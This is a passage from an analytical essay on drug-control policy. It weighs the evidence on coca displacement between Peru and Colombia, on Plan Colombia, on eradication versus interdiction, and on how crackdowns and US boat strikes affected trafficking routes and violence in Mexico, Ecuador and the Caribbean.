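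Coca grown in Colombia was close to the laboratories and did not have to be flown across a border. This would have mattered after 1995 even without interdiction, because the small firms that succeeded the Cali cartel often had no planes or Peruvian contacts and had to buy coca in Colombia. State weakness does not explain why coca growing moved from Peru to Colombia, since the Peruvian state was weak too.

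In 1991 a fungus appeared in Peru's Upper Huallaga and soon destroyed an estimated 30 percent of the coca there. The Peruvian government captured the Shining Path's leader in 1992 and, as the guerrillas weakened, had less reason to fear that eradication would drive farmers to support them. It destroyed tens of thousands of hectares of coca in the second half of the decade. Bolivia's own aggressive eradication plan halved its coca between 1998 and 2001. Peru's economy improved during the same period, which made coffee and other legal crops more attractive, while many Colombian coffee farmers were struggling. The FARC and the paramilitaries were both expanding in Colombia and encouraged coca growing because they could tax it.

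The price of coca leaf in Peru collapsed in 1995, which means that buyers had disappeared. A fungus or an eradication campaign, by contrast, makes leaf scarcer and should raise the price. Air interdiction would drive buyers away, but so would the arrest of the Cali leaders that summer. The price figures compare January with September, so they cannot be used to separate the two effects.

Friesendorf concludes that the program was a necessary but not a sufficient condition for the displacement he describes. It was clearly not sufficient, but his evidence does not show that it was necessary, since Colombian coca was already spreading and he allows that some of the shift might have happened anyway. His more cautious claim, that coca would probably have moved more slowly and to a lesser extent without the program, is easier to accept.

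### Plan Colombia

By the end of the 1990s Colombia had the world's largest coca crop, and a guerrilla army controlled much of the land where the coca grew. In September 1999 President Andrés Pastrana announced Plan Colombia, which was meant to halve illegal drug production in six years and win back territory from armed groups. The US Congress approved a first package of about $1.3 billion for Colombia and its neighbors in 2000, and the United States had provided more than $6 billion by 2008. It spent over $10 billion on counternarcotics work in Colombia between 1999 and 2018, according to US government auditors cited by Dávalos and Morales.

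Most of the early money went to the Colombian army and police. It bought helicopters and trained army units to secure the coca regions, so that planes could spray glyphosate, a common weedkiller, with less risk of being shot at. Other money paid for intercepting drug shipments, including a restart of the air interdiction program over Colombia in 2003, and a smaller share went to aid for farmers who gave up coca. At first American law allowed Colombia to use the military equipment only to fight drugs, but from 2002 Colombia could also use it against guerrillas.

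From 2001 to 2010, planes sprayed about 134,000 hectares of coca a year in Colombia, and workers uprooted about 38,000 hectares by hand. These totals are calculated from the averages per municipality that Davalos and Morales (2019) give in *Is there a balloon effect?* for the country's 1,116 contiguous municipalities. The UN survey found, on average, only 82,000 hectares of coca left at the end of each year. Planes could spray more coca in a year than was left in December only if farmers kept replanting and the planes kept coming back.

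The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in *Plan Colombia* (2008). It judged the plan's drug goals and its security goals separately.

Plan Colombia missed its target for reducing coca according to the American estimates that GAO used. Cultivation rose by about 15 percent between 2000 and 2006, to some 157,000 hectares, partly because farmers found ways to protect or replace their plants. But the American surveyors greatly enlarged the area they searched in the middle of this period, so some of the increase may have been existing coca that they had not counted before. According to the UN survey, the plan roughly met its target, as coca fell by about half, from 163,300 hectares in 2000 to 78,000 in 2006.

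GAO found that cocaine production had risen by about 4 percent. Even if the UN was right that the coca crop had shrunk, cocaine production need not have fallen, because growers can plant more productive bushes and refiners can extract more from the leaf. Friesendorf mentions such productivity gains as early as 1998 to 2001. Heroin was the exception, with Colombia's opium poppy crop and heroin production both falling by about half.

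GAO reported clear progress on security. The army and police had retaken territory and weakened the guerrillas, and murders and kidnappings had fallen, though American embassy officials warned that the gains could be reversed. Security could improve even though cocaine production had not fallen. A helicopter that carries soldiers into a guerrilla area strengthens the government there whether or not anyone grows coca nearby, and cocaine exporters can pay a weaker or different armed group for protection. American aid doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the paramilitaries also demobilized in the middle of the decade after negotiations with the government.

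### Eradication against interdiction

In *The Economics of the War on Illegal Drug Production and Trafficking* (2016), the economists Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo asked whether an additional dollar of US spending in Colombia should target coca or cocaine.

Their model treats the drug war as a fight over two things the trade needs, land for growing coca and routes out of the country. The government tries to take the land from growers by eradication and to close traffickers' routes by interdiction. Models of this kind usually make the outcome depend on what each side spends. If growers spend *d* to protect their land and the government spends *g* to take it, growers might keep a share *d*/(*d* + *φg*), where *φ* measures how effective a dollar of government spending is. When *φg* equals *d*, they keep half. Prices connect growing and trafficking, so each side's efforts change what the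 other finds worth doing.

If eradication removes a tenth of the coca, the price of leaf rises. The remaining growers then have a reason to plant more densely and spend more on defending their fields, and traffickers can easily afford the higher price. Much of the lost crop comes back, and the government has to pay again to remove it. Interdiction meets the same kind of resistance, but it destroys cocaine after growers and refiners have added most of the value it will have in Colombia. Routes are also harder to replace than leaf.

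Mejía and Restrepo fitted the model to data from Plan Colombia. They estimated that removing one more kilogram of cocaine from the retail market cost the United States about $940,000 by funding eradication and $175,000 by funding interdiction. Eradication cost five times what the kilogram would have sold for on American streets at 1992 prices, and interdiction cost nearly the full street price.

These figures are estimates of the cost of one additional kilogram, not an average for the whole campaign. They depend on how the model represents growers and traffickers, whose spending nobody can observe. The ranking is more believable than the amounts because it follows from the price chain. Earlier work by Reuter and others also found interdiction to be weak, which does not contradict Mejía and Restrepo, since interdiction can be poor value and still be much better than eradication.

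### Did spraying push coca elsewhere?

Studies that compare countries have generally found that coca growing moves from one to another. Moreno-Sánchez, Kraybill and Thompson (2003, summarized by Raffo López and colleagues) modeled Colombia's coca area from 1987 to 2001 using the price of coca base, the price of plantains, the amount of eradication, and the previous year's coca area in Peru and Bolivia. They estimated that when the coca area in Peru and Bolivia fell by 1 percent, Colombia's rose by about 1 percent.

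If Colombia's coca area grew by 1 percent for each 1 percent lost in Peru and Bolivia, the share of the loss it replaced depended on the size of each crop. In the UN figures for 1990, 1 percent was 1,716 hectares in Peru and Bolivia and 401 in Colombia, so Colombia would have replaced less than a quarter of the lost area. In 2000 the amounts were 580 and 1,633 hectares, and Colombia would have added almost three hectares for each one lost. The equal percentages are therefore compatible with weak displacement or with growth in Colombia well beyond displacement, though people sometimes take them as proof that displacement was complete.

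The study also had only 15 years of data. In that time coca growing mostly fell in Peru and rose in Colombia, and any two series with opposite trends will be strongly correlated in such a short period, whether or not one affects the other.

Raffo López and colleagues extended the period to 1990–2009 and estimated equations for all three countries jointly to allow for shocks that hit them at the same time. They also concluded that there was a balloon effect. But Dávalos and Morales object that neither this study nor an earlier one of the same kind accounts for where eradication took place. Coca growing can increase in one country because its own government has relaxed enforcement or because a neighbor has tightened it, and the two explanations have opposite implications for policy.

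The second decade also fits the balloon effect less well than the first. Between 2000 and 2010 the total area under coca in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia fell by 63,300 hectares, from 221,300 to 158,000. The UN thought that pressure in Colombia had moved some of the crop to the other two countries, but they did not replace everything that Colombia lost.

#### The view from the municipality

Within Colombia there is far more data. Dávalos and Morales used 1,116 municipalities over 15 years, from 2001 to 2015. In simplified form, their model explains the change in a municipality's coca by:

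- spraying and hand eradication there in the previous year;
- the same activities in the municipalities that border it;
- the change in coca in those neighbors;
- armed conflict, public spending and other local conditions;
- a constant for each municipality, which covers lasting features such as rainfall and remoteness;
- a constant for each year, which covers anything that affected the whole country equally.

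One study found that spraying coca in one municipality reduced new coca in neighboring ones, contrary to the balloon effect, which predicts an increase. Each hectare sprayed reduced new coca in the following year by 0.09 hectares in the same municipality and by 0.07 hectares among its neighbors. The study also gives these effects as 9 and 7 percent, which are percentages of a hectare, not of the total crop. Hand eradication reduced new coca by 0.06 hectares locally and had no effect in neighboring municipalities.

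Fear of spraying could explain the effect on neighbors. Growers told one researcher that they knew spraying was under way because they could see the planes at the airport. A farmer who expects the planes to return next month may plant less. Spraying was the main thing growers had to fear, since the police prosecuted very few of them.

The estimated effect is small, with more than six hectares of spraying needed to avoid one hectare of new coca. Spraying may not have caused all of it. The authorities sprayed where coca was abundant, often after a year of heavy planting, and an unusually large crop may shrink the next year even without spraying. Coca growing in neighboring municipalities tends to rise and fall together, so they would show the same pattern. The constants in the model remove lasting differences between places but not these temporary changes.

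An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2010, is another reason for caution. In it, Davalos and Morales found a similar local effect, 0.08 hectares, but a much smaller effect on neighbors, 0.03 hectares, and no effect from hand eradication. They found displacement only after the government allowed spraying in natural parks, whereas in the later version they found it only after the government allowed spraying in indigenous reserves. The finding that spraying did not generally push coca into neighboring areas is therefore firmer than the size of the benefit or the list of exceptions.

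Other municipal studies reached different results. Rincón-Ruiz and Kallis found in 2013 that spraying in one municipality was associated with more coca in neighboring municipalities a year later. Reyes found in 2014 that more eradication led to more coca, though less than proportionally. The first study measured a spatial correlation, which cannot separate the effect of spraying from the concentration of spray planes and coca in the same regions.

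#### How both findings can be true

Spraying could easily reduce coca growing nearby and increase it far away. Farmers in the next municipality see the planes and have reason to fear being sprayed, but that fear probably fades with distance and stops at the border. When supplies from Colombia are short, the price of leaf can rise throughout the market, so buyers may offer more to farmers in Peru.

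The municipal studies are not designed to detect a general effect of prices. If spraying 1,000 hectares in one municipality prevents 90 hectares of coca there and 70 next door, as the estimates imply, the total reduction is 160 hectares. But if the resulting shortage raises the price everywhere, and farmers in each of the 1,116 municipalities plant a quarter of a hectare more, that adds 279 hectares, and Colombia ends up with 119 hectares more than before. Because the extra planting affected every municipality equally, the model would attribute it to the constant for that year and still estimate that spraying reduced coca by 160 hectares. Any coca that moved to Peru would not appear in the data.

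There are signs of such movement over longer distances. In 2001 coca was concentrated in the Amazon region in the southeast. By 2015 there were also large clusters near the Pacific coast and in the north. In a 2008 study, Dion and Russler described growers spreading into more remote areas where the state had less presence. But the expansion of armed groups or the attraction of cheaper land could also have produced this pattern, and the maps alone don't show the cause.

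Unlike the municipal studies, the cross-country studies can detect movement between countries, but they have too few observations to identify its cause. The municipal evidence is good enough to reject the claim that spraying always moves coca to nearby areas. Displacement between countries probably occurred in the 1990s, but its amount is uncertain.

### Coca after the change of tactics

From about 2006, Colombia sprayed less coca and put more effort into eradicating it by hand, destroying laboratories and seizing cocaine on its way out of the country. Spraying fell from some 172,000 hectares in 2006 to about 100,000 in 2010. Some economists have linked the change in approach to violence in Mexico. By 2013 the UN survey found only 48,000 hectares of coca. The timing is consistent with Mejía and Restrepo's argument for interdiction, although the state was also gaining control of more territory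 in these years.

Hand eradication was slow and dangerous. Twenty people needed a day to clear one hectare, and between 2005 and 2008, guerrilla attacks and other violence killed 118 people involved in the work in Macarena National Park.

Coca growing expanded from 48,000 to 69,000 hectares in 2014, while Colombia was still spraying from the air. Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015 because of the risks of glyphosate to health and the environment, and by 2016 coca had increased by another 77,000 hectares. Supporters of spraying blamed the decision for this increase. However, the government was also negotiating peace with the FARC, which gave farmers a reason to plant coca if they expected to be paid for giving it up.

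If spraying a hectare prevents 0.16 hectares of new coca, the figure from the municipal estimates, ending a program of the average size for 2001 to 2010 would add roughly 21,000 hectares a year. Aerial spraying stopped in the autumn of 2015, so this would apply mainly to 2016 and would explain little more than a quarter of the increase.

Coca growing continued to expand long after that. World cultivation reached 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the area of 2014, according to UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*. Estimated cocaine production reached 4,100 tons (range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times the 2014 amount. Production grew faster than the area because a hectare now yields at least a third more cocaine. The comparison with 2014 somewhat exaggerates the growth because cocaine production was at a low in the mid-2010s, as Dawn noted of the similar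 comparison with 2013. Compared with 2000, the area under coca was up by about 74 percent.

Growth in the area planted with coca slowed from 35 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024. Colombia had 261,000 hectares in 2024, or 68 percent of the world total. Montes Arias (2026) reports in *El informe que Petro cuestionó confirma nuevo aumento de los cultivos* that this was 8,000 hectares more than in 2023.

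#### The dispute over yields

The Colombian survey for 2024 came out in June 2026, months late, because President Gustavo Petro had objected to the UN's method. His complaint was more about the estimate of cocaine production than about the area planted with coca. Researchers estimate production by multiplying that area by the amount of leaf a hectare yields and the amount of cocaine refiners get from the leaf. Satellites can measure the area, but someone has to visit farms to measure yields.

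UNODC (2025) reported world cocaine production of 3,708 tons for 2023, nearly 34 percent more than a year earlier. The area under coca in Colombia grew by only 10 percent. Much of the remaining increase came from updated yield data, according to Dawn. UNODC acknowledged in its survey for 2024 that the earlier method had assigned to a single year changes that took place over several, according to América TeVé's *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron las 261.000 hectáreas en 2024*. If yields rise by 8 percent a year and researchers measure them only every fourth year, the estimate stays flat for three years and then jumps by 36 percent.

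The new survey leaves out potential cocaine production. This makes the 34 percent jump in 2023 unreliable as a measure of that year's growth, but traffickers were not necessarily producing less by the end of 2023 than the UN thought. If yields had been rising unnoticed, the figures for earlier years were too low.

Market evidence also suggests that the growth is real. In *Cocaine and methamphetamine trade hits record highs*, a summary of the UN's *World Drug Report 2026*, Zohar writes that purity has been rising and prices falling in many countries. The number of users grew from 17 million in 2013 to 25 million in 2023. In 2023 authorities worldwide seized 2,275 tons, equal to 61 percent of estimated production. The true share was lower, because production figures are for pure cocaine and seized cocaine is often diluted. Still, record seizures alongside falling prices are close to what Kennedy,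 Reuter and Riley predicted in 1994 for a trade free to expand production.

In the 1990s, coca growing expanded in Colombia as it shrank in Peru and Bolivia. Between 2000 and 2024, it grew by almost 100,000 hectares in Colombia and more than doubled in the rest of the world, from about 58,000 hectares to 124,000. The "balloon effect", in which suppressing coca in one place pushes it to another, describes this later period poorly, because displacement cannot make every producer expand at once, as higher demand or better yields can.

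Coca growing also kept shifting within Colombia without aerial spraying. *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron 261.000 hectáreas* (Murcia, 2026) reports that coca in the Pacific region increased from 107,078 hectares in 2023 to 121,612 in 2024. That was more than the national increase, so the rest of the country must have lost about 6,500 hectares. The survey describes growth near the borders with Ecuador and Venezuela and declines in other parts of the southwest. Someone who saw only these regional figures might easily attribute them to spraying.

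Petro says his government stopped coca cultivation from expanding and that the crop has since begun to shrink, but the survey ends in 2024 and shows a small increase that year. He put more emphasis on seizures, which reached 889 tons in Colombia in 2024, and on offering small growers legal alternatives. Abelardo de la Espriella, elected to succeed him in August 2026, campaigned on resuming spraying, but with biological herbicides.

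## What crackdowns on transit do to routes and violence

Cocaine has to cross other countries to reach its buyers, and governments put much of their effort into stopping it on the way. A crackdown on transit can push traffickers onto other routes, as the campaign around Florida did in the 1980s. It can also make cocaine scarce for a while, which raises the value of whatever gets through. Either effect can lead to killings far from the crackdown.

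The best evidence comes from Mexico after December 2006, when President Felipe Calderón sent the army against traffickers. He deployed 6,500 troops in his second week in office and had about 45,000 in the field when his term ended in 2012. More than 50,000 people died in drug-related violence in those years. It is hard to know how many of these deaths the crackdown caused, because governments send troops where violence is already bad or where they expect it to get worse. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) avoids this problem by studying close elections.

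### Elections the PAN barely won

Calderón belonged to the conservative National Action Party (PAN), and PAN mayors had the means and the motive to help him. Mexican mayors appoint the local police chief, and local police know who passes through town, which federal forces need to know to make arrests. Mayors could not run for a second consecutive term, so their next job depended largely on party leaders.

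When a few votes decide an election, the winner is close to a matter of chance, whereas towns that vote heavily for the PAN probably differ in many ways from those that vote heavily against it. Dell compared 70 municipalities where the PAN won by five percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008 with 82 where it lost by five points or less. The two groups were alike on 25 measures, including income, population and distance from the United States, and their homicide rates had followed the same course for 17 years. She fitted a separate trend line to the outcomes on each side of a tied vote and estimated the effect of a PAN victory as the gap between the two lines at the tie.

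After the new mayors took office, municipalities where the PAN had narrowly won had 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 inhabitants than those where it had narrowly lost, with a margin of error of about 18. In a city of 300,000, that is about 100 more deaths a year. Drug-related killings doubled where the PAN lost and increased 5.5-fold where it won. The gap lasted through the mayors' three-year terms and remained after their successors took over.

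Most of the dead were traffickers killed by other traffickers. The increase was concentrated where a major trafficking organization bordered a rival's territory, and a PAN victory there added 31 homicides per 100,000. Where the neighbors were allies, it added 9, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and where only a local gang was present, it added none. Dell concludes that arrests weakened the organization in control and gave its rivals a chance to take the territory. The rivals ran little risk of prison, since police made an arrest in under 20 percent of Mexican homicides, and in under 4 percent in Chihuahua, one of the most violent states.

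She also found that violence did not rise when the two main parties other than the PAN replaced each other. This suggests that a change of party does not by itself raise violence by ending old arrangements between officials and traffickers. Rough government data on corrupt mayors show little difference between the PAN and other parties.

The army and federal police do not release records of where they sent their forces, so the evidence that PAN mayors brought crackdowns is indirect. Under PAN mayors, there were more deaths in clashes between police and criminals and about twice as many arrests of high-level traffickers. Dell's calculation that crackdowns caused at least half of the national rise in homicides is less certain than the comparison it rests on, because it extends a result from 152 closely contested municipalities to the whole country.

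### Where the drugs went instead

If some towns became more dangerous for traffickers, drugs should have started to turn up in others. To predict where, Dell built a model of the Mexican road network. In the model, one unit of drugs travels from each municipality that grows marijuana or opium poppy, or has a major methamphetamine laboratory, by the shortest route to a border crossing or port. When a narrowly elected PAN mayor takes office, the model closes that municipality and moves the traffic to the shortest remaining route. Suppose a load travels 800 kilometers through one town, and the best alternative is 850 kilometers through another. When the first town closes, the model reroutes the load through the second, for reasons unrelated to the second town's politics. Dell can then check whether the police there begin to seize more drugs.

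When a municipality acquired a predicted route, the chance that police would seize marijuana, heroin or methamphetamine there in a given month rose from 5.4 to 7 percent. Dell also reports that the value of seizures rose by about 18 percent, but that figure depends on the unit of measurement. She used the logarithm of the value in dollars and entered zero for months without a seizure. If a typical seizure is worth $40,000, whose natural logarithm is 10.6, then 1.6 more months with a seizure in every hundred raise the average logarithm by 0.17, which accounts for the whole 18 percent increase. If she had measured value in thousands of dollars, the same seizures would give an increase of only about 6 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that seizures became more frequent, but weak evidence of how much more the police seized.

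Dell found no evidence that seizures rose on the new routes because police there were working harder. Busier police should have found more cocaine too, and they did not. Her model leaves cocaine out because it came ashore at shifting points along the Pacific coast and usually traveled by other roads, so her findings apply to it only by analogy. The result also held when she excluded the neighbors of the PAN municipalities, where federal troops might have been active. When she simulated closing randomly chosen towns instead, 1,000 times, the effect on the value of seizures was almost always far smaller than the effect of the actual closures.

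Crackdowns displaced much less violence than drug traffic. In municipalities that acquired a route, the chance of at least one drug-related homicide in a month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. Each additional route added about 0.54 homicides per 100,000, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. By Dell's rough calculation, crackdowns caused about 30 times as much violence where they took place as along the alternative routes. Because her map of routes is imperfect, this calculation would miss some violence elsewhere, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference.

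The study can establish that some of the traffic moved, but it cannot give a leakage rate without figures for the flow along each road.

In the model, blocking the busiest road does little to hurt traffickers if there is a good detour. Dell simulated a government that could triple the cost of using 25 stretches of road. The most damaging choice raised traffickers' total costs by 17 percent, and those stretches were not the 25 busiest. In a version of the model where traffickers get in each other's way at crowded border crossings, 15 percent of the stretches were places where an obstacle would lower traffickers' total costs. Each trafficker picks the route that suits him best, so too many end up at the same crossing, and an obstacle that spreads them out can leave them better off as a group.

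*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca and colleagues, 2019) simulates cocaine smuggling through Central America with an agent-based model, in which many separate decision-makers follow simple rules and learn from what happens to them. Traffickers avoid places where they have recently lost cocaine, and interdiction forces go where they expect to find it. In the simulation, smuggling kept spreading to new places as interdiction forces chased it, much as it had in reality, and the researchers concluded that interdiction itself causes the spread. This is weaker evidence than Dell's because they built the traffickers' evasion into the rules. The model makes it plausible that evasion could produce the pattern on its own, but growing shipments could also have pushed smugglers into new places.

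### How scarcity raises the stakes

A crackdown can increase violence even if trafficking routes stay the same. Cocaine users do not cut back much when the price rises, so a shortage can increase their total spending. If seizures remove 10 percent of the supply and the price rises by 20 percent, users spend 8 percent more (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Traffickers who lose their loads are worse off, but those who still have cocaine and a way to deliver it earn more. This gives traffickers more reason to fight over routes and loads, as NAFTA did for some smuggling corridors in Mexico.

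Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, tested this idea in Mexico using seizures made in Colombia. Those seizures should affect Mexican traffickers only by leaving them with less cocaine to sell, whereas seizures in Mexico often come with arrests and raids that can themselves cause violence. Colombia had turned from eradication toward interdiction around 2006, and the amount it seized varied a good deal from month to month. The researchers removed longer trends from the data for December 2006 to December 2010 and checked whether more people died in Mexico in months when Colombia seized more.

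In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the researchers report that a 1 percent increase in Colombian cocaine seizures raised the homicide rate by 0.06 to 0.09 percent in Mexico as a whole and by 0.12 to 0.16 percent in the fifth of municipalities closest to the American border. In a month when Colombia seized twice as much as in another, Mexico would have had 4 to 7 percent more homicides, and the border area 9 to 12 percent more. Among municipalities with cartels, the additional violence appeared only where two or more operated, as one would expect if they were fighting each other for the money.

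From these results, Castillo and colleagues estimate that the fall in Colombian supply accounts for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009. That estimate is less convincing than the monthly comparison. According to the summary, larger seizures cut Colombia's cocaine supply from 522 tonnes to 200 in those years. But annual seizures grew by only 76 tonnes, from 127 to 203, which is less than a quarter of the 322-tonne fall in supply. The rest must reflect lower production or errors in estimating it.

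American prices also do not fit a fall as steep as 62 percent. The price of a pure gram bought in small amounts rose 37 percent, from about $135 in 2006 to $185 in 2009. If Americans had bought 62 percent less cocaine at the higher price, their spending would have dropped by almost half, and by the researchers' own reasoning Mexican traffickers would have had less to fight over. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces consumption by 0.5 percent, then consumption fell by about 15 percent and spending rose by 17 percent. The shortage in the United States must therefore have been much smaller than the drop in the Colombian figures. Some of the missing cocaine would have gone to other countries, and the Colombian figures may have included some that was never produced.

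Even if the estimate is right, at least 86 percent of the increase had other causes. Dell attributes at least half to crackdowns, which is compatible with the estimate, but one cannot simply add the two shares, because scarcity and crackdowns seem to have reinforced each other. Colombian seizures led to more violence in municipalities that had traditionally supported the PAN, where the researchers think the government removed cartel leaders more often.

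### Why removing a leader can make his rivals fight

Castillo and Kronick (2020), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, explain how these two pressures might work together. In their model, trafficking organizations compete for smuggling routes, and each one's share of the routes equals its share of total spending on fighting. If every organization doubles its spending, none gains territory, so all of them would be better off keeping the peace. They can do so as long as each leader expects to lose more from the war that follows an attack than he gains from the attack.

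Suppose two organizations divide routes that earn $100 million a year. At peace, each makes $50 million. If one attacks by surprise, it can take nearly all $100 million in the first year. From then on they are at war, and in the model each spends $25 million a year fighting to hold half the routes, leaving a profit of $25 million. Let *β* be what a dollar next year is worth to a leader today. Peace is then worth 50/(1 − *β*) to him, while an attack is worth 100 + 25*β*/(1 − *β*). Peace is the better choice if *β* is at least two-thirds.

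In the model, *β* is the ordinary preference for having money sooner, say 0.9, multiplied by the chance that the leader will still be in charge next year. If that chance is 90 percent, *β* is 0.81 and the peace holds. If the government begins hunting leaders and the chance drops to 70 percent, *β* falls to 0.63, and the leader does better to attack now.

The leader who attacks may be one the government has not targeted. When the government kills one boss, or even publishes a most-wanted list, the others have reason to doubt that they will be around to benefit from a long peace. Castillo and Kronick therefore expect violence to spread well beyond the dead boss's territory, and sometimes to begin before any boss has been killed.

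Peace is also harder to keep among more organizations. By the same calculation, six organizations need a *β* of at least 0.86 and sixteen need 0.94. Dell counts six major organizations in Mexico in 2007 and sixteen by 2011, as leadership disputes split some of them. But the model keeps the number fixed, so it cannot represent an organization that breaks apart after losing its leader, which may be one of the main ways such losses cause violence.

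In this model, higher profits do not break the peace, because they raise both the gains from an attack and the future income the attacker would lose. Once the peace has failed, violence rises with profits. Castillo and Kronick repeated the scarcity study with data from before 2006 and found that interdiction had not driven violence among Mexican traffickers in that period. Their model predicts this if leaders felt secure until Calderón took office. But his crackdown also changed much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of how long leaders expected to last.

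Castillo and Kronick also cite Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, who found in 2015 that the campaign to arrest and kill cartel leaders had raised the homicide rate. Calderón and her colleagues suggested other reasons for the increase. Lieutenants may fight over the succession, rivals may attack a weakened organization, its new bosses may punish members they distrust, and cartels may strike back at the state. Most of this violence would occur in or near the lost leader's territory, whereas shorter time horizons, the cause Castillo and Kronick propose, should also lead to fighting between other organizations. Castillo and Kronick concede that there are too few cases to tell the explanations apart. Dell's finding that the killings clustered where rivals shared a border fits an attack on a weakened neighbor at least as well as it fits their theory.

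Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, led the powerful Jalisco New Generation Cartel until he was killed in early 2026. His death could provide another test of Castillo and Kronick's explanation. Reprisals by his own men or a struggle over his succession would not be evidence for it, since the other explanations predict the same. A lasting increase in fighting between other organizations, in states where his cartel had little presence, would be much stronger support.

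Castillo and Kronick's argument leaves room for the police to discourage violence by going after only the organization that broke the peace. This shortens only the attacker's time horizon, which gives every organization a reason not to attack. Cracking down on everyone whenever violence rises can backfire, because it may raise profits for all. Castillo and Kronick point to Rio de Janeiro, where a police program meant to retake territory, rather than end drug sales, reduced fighting in areas that several gangs contested. Targeting the attacker requires police who can tell which side attacked and who are not working for one of them. The government cannot count on either condition in Mexico, where traffickers have long bought official protection.

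### Ecuador

Ecuador lies between Colombia and Peru, the two largest coca growers, but for a long time it was fairly peaceful. Its homicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 2018 to above 40 by 2023, one of the highest in the world. Over the same years the country became a major corridor for Colombian cocaine, much of which left the port of Guayaquil in shipping containers bound for Europe, often among bananas.

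Rerouting explains this change less well than it explains the move from Florida to Mexico, because no single crackdown elsewhere came just before it. Colombia was producing far more cocaine than before, some of it close to the Ecuadorian border, and Ecuador's busy container ports were a convenient place to ship it from. Traffic through Ecuador could therefore grow without any decline on other routes. Scarcity explains the change even less well, since cocaine was becoming more plentiful and cheaper.

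Castillo and Kronick's model requires only that control of the routes become more profitable, which can result from a larger volume of cocaine as well as from a higher price. The loss of a leader probably mattered too. In December 2020 a gunman killed Jorge Luis Zambrano, the head of Los Choneros, then Ecuador's dominant gang. The groups allied under him split, and two months later a series of prison massacres began. Because the killer was not acting for the state, Ecuador's experience is better evidence of what happens when a dominant leader is killed than of the effects of enforcement.

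Enforcement may now be contributing to an increase in cocaine shipments to Ecuador. According to *Why US airstrikes are failing to stop the global cocaine boom*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint, traffickers are sending more cocaine south to Ecuador, and through Bolivia and Paraguay toward the Atlantic, while American forces attack smugglers' boats.

### The American boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats that it accused of carrying drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Thirteen months later, American officials said the strikes had destroyed more than 70 boats, killed nearly 240 people and deprived traffickers of $1.5 billion worth of cocaine. Southern Command, which runs American military operations in the region, announced another strike on 30 November 2026 in a statement quoted in DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike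 narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026). That strike raised the death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The administration says the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels, but it has offered little evidence about the people on board, and some military legal scholars consider the strikes extrajudicial killings.

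The strikes are an unusually severe test of interdiction, because crews that the Coast Guard would once have arrested now risk death. *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report*, a July 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a document in which DEA analysts assessed the results. Two months into the campaign, the analysts had found that it was disrupting smuggling routes and that cocaine prices and drug-related violence had risen. They later found that smugglers had adapted and prices had returned to their earlier level, and wrote that "price and availability have not been noticeably affected".

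After Peru began shooting down smugglers' planes in 1995, prices also rose and then fell back as smugglers adapted, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. The newspaper's account of violence rising along with prices fits the scarcity mechanism, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't say where the violence occurred. Two months is also a short time to tell an effect from ordinary variation.

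The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that traffickers have been adapting for decades and that this does not make the pressure ineffective. He said their adaptation shows that the campaign is imposing "systemic friction on their operations". But in March, the general in charge of the strikes, Francis Donovan, had told senators that the strikes were "probably not the most effective tool", though one of many he wanted to use.

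Adapting costs traffickers money, as Parnell says, but the amounts are probably small compared with the price of cocaine. A smuggler told the Wall Street Journal that a man might be offered about $54,000 for a trip. If a boat carries a tonne of cocaine and a crew of four, each paid that much, their wages come to $216 a kilogram. Wholesale cocaine sold for about $16,500 a kilogram in Miami in the summer of 2026, so tripling the crew's pay would add less than 3 percent to the price. An Ecuadorian naval intelligence official said that traffickers did not mind paying five or even ten times as much for freight.

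The amount of cocaine destroyed is also modest. If American officials based their $1.5 billion figure on wholesale prices of $16,500 to $25,000 a kilogram, the boats were carrying 60 to 91 tonnes, at most about 2 percent of what the world produced in thirteen months at the 2024 rate. Colombia alone seized roughly ten times as much in 2024.

President Donald Trump has said repeatedly that drug smuggling by sea has fallen by 97 or 98 percent. Cocaine prices make this very hard to believe, unless traffickers found other ways to bring in almost all of the cocaine no longer arriving by sea. A senior DEA official put the wholesale price in Florida at $13,000 to $15,000 a kilogram, about half what it had been five years earlier. Mint reports a price of $16,500 in Miami, compared with $22,000 to $25,000 in the past. The two current figures come from different sources, so the gap between them doesn't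 show that prices have begun to rise. Pentagon officials also told senators in June that the purity of seized cocaine had not fallen, another sign that dealers were not running short.

Low cocaine prices rule out a large and lasting shortage, but the boat strikes may still have had some effect. Much of the price decline probably came before September 2025, as production in Colombia grew, and cocaine might be even cheaper without the strikes. American forces also captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and killed the leader of the Tren de Aragua gang during the same period, so the effect of the boat strikes would be hard to isolate even with better data.

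There is more evidence for changes of route and method. According to the DEA assessment, traffickers have switched to larger boats, fly more cocaine east to Guyana and Suriname, and keep close to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire. On the Guajira peninsula in northern Colombia, they allegedly pay officials for the locations of American ships, then launch their boats once the ships have left. Colombian navy divers are finding more metal containers of cocaine bolted to the hulls of freighters. A Colombian army officer said smuggling on the Amazon's rivers had increased as a direct response to the strikes.

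Some of these changes may be due more to record production than to the strikes, since a growing trade would use more routes anyway. The Amazon rivers also lead to the Atlantic and to buyers in Europe, so cocaine found there would not necessarily have gone to Florida by speedboat otherwise. The shift toward the coast is easier to attribute to the strikes, because the same speedboats are avoiding the waters where American forces attack them.

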